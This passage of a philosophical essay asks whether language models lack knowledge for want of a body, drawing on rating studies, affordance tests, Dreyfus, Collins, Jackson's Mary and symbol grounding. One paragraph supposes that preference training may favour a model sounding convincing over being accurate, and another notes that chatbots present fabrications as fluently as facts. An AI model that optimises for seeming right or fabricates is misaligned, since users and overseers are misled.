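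Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, show how much a model's agreement with people can improve without any new experience. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's pattern of sensory and motor ratings correlated with people's at only 0.192. For sight alone the correlation was −0.08, even though the model accepts images as input. After fine-tuning on people's ratings of English words, the overall correlation was 0.724 on a separate set of words. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577. It also raised the correlation for movement from 0.105 to 0.345, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

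Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can steer a model towards more "embodied" representations. But the fine-tuning only gave the model more ratings that people had produced, with nothing to see or touch. High agreement with human ratings is therefore poor evidence of anything like sensory experience. Low agreement is equally poor evidence that a body is necessary, since fine-tuning on a modest number of ratings closed much of the gap. Part of the original problem may have been the rating task itself, because fine-tuning the model on questions and answers instead hardly improved its ratings.

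Other studies of this kind of knowledge disagree, perhaps because they measure different things. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o distributed their ratings across the senses much as people do, while GPT-3.5's distribution was less similar. Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, gave models the instructions originally written for people and found that the models had difficulty matching people's ratings.

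Models may also do worse when they have to choose what to mention. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts and found a large and consistent gap between the models and people. It also cites work in which models could approximate people's ratings of emotion and sensation. So a model may answer reasonably when asked about the bodily feelings involved in an abstract idea, but still leave them out when asked only to describe the idea.

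The experiments with invented code names avoided the problem of testimony by controlling what the model read. None of these studies did the equivalent, such as training a model on text without descriptions of colour and then testing it on colour.

### Unusual uses of objects

Another way to limit the role of testimony is to ask about things people seldom write about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that language models can learn what objects are for mostly because texts mention it. Any model could learn from text that people sit on chairs, for example. Unusual uses are a better test, because someone who has handled a newspaper can see that it would work as a fan, even if they have never read of that use.

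Psychologists call the actions that an object makes possible its affordances. In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson compared people's judgements about affordances with those of a statistical model of word meanings. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which Tom, tired of blowing on the coals, grabs either a rock or a newspaper to fan the flames. People see at once that the rock is no use, but the statistical model did not distinguish between possible and impossible uses. According to Glenberg, people simulate the action using their own experience of sensing and moving, while the model has only patterns of words.

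*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with neural language models. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to whether the object could do the job, and it accounted for just a third of that factor's effect on how sensible people judged a sentence to be. The remaining two thirds could come from bodily experience, as Glenberg would say, or from knowledge that GPT-3 lacked but a better model could get from text.

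The second possibility is worth taking seriously because of the difference between GPT-3 and the other models in that study. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) also cites studies of analogies and mathematics in which the latest models handle novel tasks better than smaller ones do. But models have not always done well on questions about object use. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 questions to test models that take both images and text. Of these questions, 718 were about uses that depend on context, for instance because they change over time, vary between cultures or are misleading. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of the best models, answered 18.05% of all the questions exactly right, while people scored between 81.25% and 85.34%.

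Learning from images of objects was evidently not enough for these models to match people on this test. This does not show that they needed bodies, because Wang's questions also require models to understand context and avoid misleading cues, and the results are for models from 2025 or earlier.

### Learning from how objects move

A photograph of a ball does not show how the ball moves when someone pushes it. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned from movement instead of text, by predicting the paths of objects in simulated interactions. Its internal representations distinguished objects' affordances, including some it had not observed. On first inspection, the differences made sense; rolling, for example, involved rotation. Networks trained on 3D simulations did better than conventional computer vision models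 trained on a similar task with 2D images.

This avoids the problem of testimony, because the network learned from trajectories rather than descriptions. V-JEPA also learned its expectations about hidden objects without descriptions, from video. However, both networks learned by predicting what would happen, which is possible without acting. These results show that a model can learn something about what objects do from data other than language, but they don't show that it needs a body to do so.

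A robot's data would also include which movements the robot made and what happened as a result. Xu and colleagues see promise in vision-language-action models such as RT-2, which control a robot's movements in response to images and instructions. A robot that can pick up a cup has a skill that a description of cups does not provide. But these models typically start from a network already trained on text and images, so some of their success may come from that earlier training.

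Researchers could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with the robot's movements in its training data and one without. If only the copy trained with the movements could pick up unfamiliar objects, that would show that action data had contributed to the skill. Asking both copies the question about the rock and the newspaper would test whether practice at moving objects also improves a model's judgements about uses it has never tried.

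## Whether lacking a body limits the comparison with human knowledge

Experiments with robots could show whether handling objects helps a model learn about them. Some philosophers go further and claim that a system without a body cannot have certain kinds of knowledge at all, however well it performs. Their reasons differ with the kind of knowledge, so an argument that no computer can be a skilled carpenter may have no bearing on whether a computer can know what "carpenter" means.

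### Skill and the body

In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. He and his brother Stuart later described how people become experts. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience she relies on them less, and eventually she sees what a situation requires and does it. Dreyfus called this skilful coping. He thought that experts' bodies respond to the situation directly, and he denied that experts are still following the rules too fast to notice.

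This was a strong objection to the AI of the time, which relied on explicit rules, but neural networks don't work from a list of such rules. Some expertise also hardly depends on having a body. The Dreyfus brothers' examples included chess masters, and AlphaZero, which has no body, plays better than any of them. The argument is more convincing for carpentry, where part of the skill is adjusting one's grip to the feel of the wood.

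Someone who cannot perform an action may still know how to do it. In an example from Stanley and Williamson, a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. But she learned by playing, which a text-only model has never been able to do, and Dreyfus's argument is about what people gain from that practice.

Polanyi thought the body plays a role in all knowledge. Someone exploring a dark cave with a stick at first feels the stick press against her palm. With practice, she attends *from* that pressure *to* the wall at the stick's tip. Polanyi called this "dwelling in" the stick, and thought people dwell in their bodies in the same way whenever they perceive anything. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi’s Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, applies the idea to reading. A reader attends from the letters c, a and t to the word "cat", and loses sight of the word if she stares at the letters one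 by one.

Lowney sees strong similarities between this structure and neural networks. These similarities challenge Polanyi's view that tacit knowledge separates people from machines because machines operate by explicit principles. Lowney therefore distinguishes them on other grounds, arguing that people and animals dwell in their bodies and experience meaning, while networks do not. His argument depends on networks having no experience, which is disputed.

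### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks that the body explains less than Dreyfus and Polanyi supposed. In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge by the reason people have not stated it:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that others lack it.
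- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Balancing on a bicycle is an example.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among its members. Cycling in traffic requires it, because a cyclist has to know what local drivers expect of her.

Collins argues that knowing how to balance on a bicycle is tacit only because people are too slow to use the rules. On an asteroid with almost no gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could keep it upright by following written instructions. A machine that calculates fast enough could do the same on Earth. Collins therefore regards collective knowledge as the real obstacle for machines, because it requires socialisation. If he is right, a machine with a bicycle to steer could acquire from rules the skill that philosophers most often use to illustrate bodily knowledge.

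### Fluency without practice

Collins, who is not a physicist, spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and in the late 1990s he noticed that he was arguing with them about technical questions. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) claim that a person can come to understand a practice fully through its language alone. They mean the kind of understanding that a conversation can test, which does not include being able to ride a bicycle, since nobody learns that by talking about it.

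Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, supports this with an argument from the division of labour. A project in gravitational-wave physics employs many specialists. None of them can do most of the others' work, but they have to understand it to coordinate, and they gain that understanding mainly by talking. An outsider who is fluent in their language but has no speciality differs from each of them by perhaps a single practical skill. The same reasoning explains how a technical manager can run such a project, or how someone can be a good coach without having been a top player.

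Collins and Evans also tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions a member of some group and a person pretending to be one, then tries to tell them apart. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. Collins and Evans expected blind people posing as sighted to reveal the limits of learning from language, and were surprised when no limit appeared. They admit that such tests are hard to interpret, because a person who fails may not have had enough conversation to learn from, and one who passes may have learned partly by other means.

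Dreyfus did not accept that anyone could fully understand a practice without engaging in it. He and Collins argued about this for over twenty years, often using Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Dreyfus explained the remark by saying that a lion's body and life are too different from ours. Its knees do not bend like a person's, for instance, so it would have no concept of a chair. Collins replied that this confuses the individual with the group. Lions as a group would have no word for chairs, but a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do.

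The case of Madeleine seemed to support Collins. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her as blind and severely disabled from birth but fluent in conversation. Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project, took her as evidence that a computer could learn language without a human-like body. Selinger and Mix (2004) countered in *On interactional expertise* that Collins misunderstood embodiment. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Evan Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Madeleine does not meet that challenge because she has a sense of up and down, front and back, and movement. Collins conceded that he had shown less than he thought, but replied that Selinger's argument required only a very minimal body, and that researchers should find out how the capacity for socialisation changes as a body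 becomes more minimal.

By 2020 Collins had gone further. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, surrounded by talk, and never learn to speak. He concluded that immersion works only for a creature with the right kind of brain. Madeleine had one because her species had evolved it along with human bodies and human speech, an advantage that computers do not share. He therefore distinguishes three senses in which knowledge might require a body:

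| What the knower might need | Madeleine | A text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| A body that can carry out the practice | No | No |
| A body with basic senses, such as balance and movement | Yes | No |
| A brain that evolved with the bodies of a language-using species | Yes | No |

Collins denies that understanding a practice requires a body that can carry it out. He thinks nobody has yet shown that basic senses are necessary, or said which ones would be enough. He leaves open whether engineers could build an artificial brain that learns human culture through talk. Chatbots have become far more fluent since he wrote, but this only partly answers Selinger's challenge, because they learned from the writing of people who had bodies.

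### Reading instead of talking

Reading may also be a poor substitute for belonging to a community. Collins argued in 2024 that learning from the internet is not socialisation, and that this helps explain why chatbots present fabrications as fluently as facts. Collins and Thorne (2026) develop the point in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* with an example. Collins had once shown gravitational-wave physicists a radical critique of their detectors, written by a physics professor. One physicist called it professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the paper's citations stayed within a small circle, and something about its style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mostly through conversation in closed groups, which language models cannot access.

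However, the physicists were able to give Collins most of their reasons, and he published them as a list that a model can now read. Much of this knowledge was therefore tacit only in his relational sense. The list does not cover how to apply those reasons, such as how much self-citation is too much.

Collins and Thorne also discuss the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. In 2023 ChatGPT failed Colin Fraser's altered version, the "Dumb Monty Hall problem". About a year later, language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new writing about the altered puzzle, or to corrections that people made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. When they invented another variant, the models' answers again differed starkly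 from people's, but they expect that gap to close for the same reasons. However, it would also close if models became better at reasoning. Only testing models on variants that haven't been published could distinguish the two explanations.

These obstacles do not come from lacking a body. Someone in Madeleine's position could sit in on the physicists' conversations, and a model could learn from recordings of them. The obstacle is more serious where no such conversations take place. Collins suggests that front-line combat may be one such case, because soldiers seem reluctant to describe the worst of it to people who were not there. If so, a model may have no way of learning what war is like, and the same is true of young people who have only heard about it.

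### Mary and the colour red

Frank Jackson's thought experiment from 1982 concerns a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. She seems to learn something, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that she had not known all the facts, so some facts are not physical. (He later changed his mind.)

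Mary could have matched other people's colour judgements before she left the room, because she knew that people find red closer to orange than to blue, and by how much. A text-only model whose ratings matched people's perfectly would only be doing what Mary could already do. If Jackson is right that she still had something to learn, the match is no evidence that the model knows what red looks like. It isn't evidence against this either, since people who have seen red give the same ratings.

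David Lewis replied that Mary gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact. Malik similarly treats knowing what a melody sounds like as a basic kind of know-how. On Lewis's view, a text-only model lacks a set of abilities, some of which other systems might have. A vision model, for instance, can pick out the red objects in a photograph. But Lewis meant the ability to remember and imagine an experience, so a vision model without any experience would share at most Mary's outward ability to recognise red things.

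One objection to Lewis is that people can know what something looks like without having these abilities. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows how it looks, but a minute later she may be unable to imagine it or distinguish it from a slightly darker one. Intellectualists object instead that if knowing how to imagine red consists in knowing a fact, then Mary has learned a fact after all. Earl Conee proposed a view close to Russell's, that Mary gains acquaintance with the colour rather than a fact or an ability.

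Jackson, Lewis and Conee disagree about what Mary gains by seeing red, but they all assume that she has the experience, so their arguments cannot establish whether a model has any. The arguments do show that Mary's gain depends on experiencing colour. Having a body does not guarantee that experience, since Mary had a healthy body before she saw red.

### What the words are about

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, because each definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols and never to the things they stand for. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

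In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting what each will send, though it has never seen anything they mention. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk and can even respond to plans for a coconut catapult with something like "Great idea". Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

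A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice about the bear, because the web contains far more than two people's messages. The example was therefore probably wrong as a prediction about performance. But Bender and Koller's main argument was that, in principle, a system trained only on words has no access to meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language.

One of the replies Millière and Buckner set out starts from Saul Kripke's theory of names. A person can refer to Aristotle without having met him or knowing much about him, because she learned the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Kripke, however, required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear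 whether models have intentions. Some philosophers would drop this requirement or accept the model's design as a substitute for intentions. New names are harder to explain, because no earlier speaker has used them. For example, a model can name part of a picture it has just drawn in text characters.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for the connection to the world inside the model, in the function of its internal states. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but not of making a noise, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. The training text already links a model's internal states to the world, since people's dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. But next-token prediction alone seems to give these states only the function of predicting text. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can give internal states the function of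 representing the world, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for having such states. A robot with cameras would still lack them if its training had not selected for accuracy about the world.

Their argument depends on what this training rewards. Raters can only prefer answers that seem accurate to them, so training may favour states that help the model sound convincing. Accurate and convincing answers overlap a good deal, but helping the model sound convincing is a different function from helping it be accurate.

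In a 2023 paper, Chalmers argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any capacity to sense. If so, a model's lack of senses does not prove that it lacks thought or understanding. But this possibility does not show that any existing model is a pure thinker. It is also easier to imagine such a being thinking about numbers than about physical things such as bears.

Defenders of embodiment reply that these arguments leave out most of what a word means to people. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* gives the example of a paper sandwich wrapper. People who know how the wrapper feels can see other uses for it, such as scrunching it into a ball to throw, just as they can see that the newspaper could fan the coals. Models have indeed matched people's ratings least well for movement. But Madeleine probably could not have scrunched up a wrapper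 either, and Sacks did not conclude that she failed to understand such words.

### Whether models differ in kind

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Cincinnati, thinks language models differ from human cognition in kind, not just in degree. In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), he argues that a science of cognition must study humans as embodied, social animals in their material and cultural surroundings. In the university's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he adds that language models often make things up, need far more training than people do, and do not know what their words mean.

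These reasons vary in strength. Models and people differ in how much training they receive, but that doesn't settle what models end up knowing. Fabrication is a fault, but giving the same model a camera and wheels would not obviously fix it. Chemero's deeper point is probably that words get their meaning from a life in which things matter to the speaker. He cites a volume on the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn. An animal, by contrast, has to keep itself alive, so food and danger matter to it.

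*Large Models of What?* (2024) makes a similar case from enactive cognitive science, which understands thinking as something living bodies do in their surroundings. It treats language as an activity that people take part in at some risk to themselves, rather than as a body of text. One of its examples is "algospeak", code words for getting round automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "dead". A model can learn "unalive" from text, but people invented the word because they needed to say something that a platform might remove.

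This is a good reason to accept the more modest part of Chemero's conclusion, that language models should not be treated as theories of human cognition. It is a weaker reason to deny that they know anything, because a system could accurately represent where the bear is without caring whether the bear eats it.

### Two tempting inferences

The fact that people acquire some knowledge through their bodies does not show that nothing could acquire it otherwise, although many arguments for embodiment rely on this inference. Children learn to count on their fingers, for example, but a network can learn to add without having any. The inference also needs the premise that nothing else could supply what the body supplies.

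According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, embodied and enactive theories long held that a system could not use language as well as chatbots now do without a living being's perspective on what matters to it. Either language models have such a perspective without being alive, or using language this well does not require one. Either way, these theorists inferred too much from the human case.

The inference from lacking a body to lacking knowledge is much stronger when the body is part of what someone knows, rather than only part of how she learned it. Cycling consists in controlling a bicycle with one's body, so reading could not fully replace the body. Collins's point about cats and dogs is also a serious argument, because every creature known to have learned a language by immersion has had a human body and a human brain. However, it shows only that immersion is not enough for cats and dogs,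 and does not establish that their bodies are the reason.

A model can match people's judgements without having the same knowledge, although defenders of language models are tempted to infer one from the other. Mary in her room is a counterexample to that inference, as are the two networks that produced identical sums by the clock and pizza methods. A more careful version appeals to the best explanation. If a model agreed with people on an open-ended range of new questions, including ones nobody had written about, shared knowledge would explain the agreement better than luck or memory.

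As a rival explanation, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, so a model could produce human-like text by modelling those patterns, without any mental capacities. If they are right, the match should be weaker on topics people have said little about. The poor results on movement fit this prediction, but the lack of a body could also explain them.

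### How far the limit extends

The best example for Dreyfus's view of skill is a craft in which the practitioner responds to what she feels in her hands and has never discussed it. The best example for Collins's view is a manager who has never built a detector but makes technical decisions as well as people who have. Both can be right, because the first example concerns physical performance and the second concerns technical judgement. A text-only model cannot perform the craft physically, and it lacks whatever practitioners learn by doing but never express. That limit does not extend to chess, translation or arithmetic, or to practical judgements that people discuss at length.

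A model's access to collective knowledge is limited by whether it can belong to the community that holds it. Collins can argue that a community's standards keep changing and that its members correct one another, whereas a model is mostly trained on what they wrote down afterwards. His critics can answer that a model could also take part in conversations and learn from the corrections. A body would help only to the extent that people refuse to accept, trust or talk freely to something without one.

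If a model has never experienced colour, it is not acquainted with any colour, however accurate its ratings are. Followers of Jackson or Russell will say that such a model lacks something no further text could provide. Followers of Lewis will say that it lacks only abilities, which it might gain with the right sensors and internal states. Neither group can infer from a model's lack of limbs that it has no experience.

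Word meaning depends least on the individual speaker having a body. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. If people can borrow reference in this way, a model's lack of direct contact with elms does not by itself make its word meaningless. The sceptic's best answer is that Putnam had encountered trees of some kind and meant to talk about them, whereas a text-only model would be borrowing the reference of every word it has. Both sides can still accept that a whole community cannot rely on borrowing alone. Collins holds that a practice language could not arise among people who only talked, because someone has to carry out the practice, and Kripke's chains of reference have to begin with someone who encountered the thing named. A group of text-only models with no access to people's words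 could not have given "elm" its meaning.
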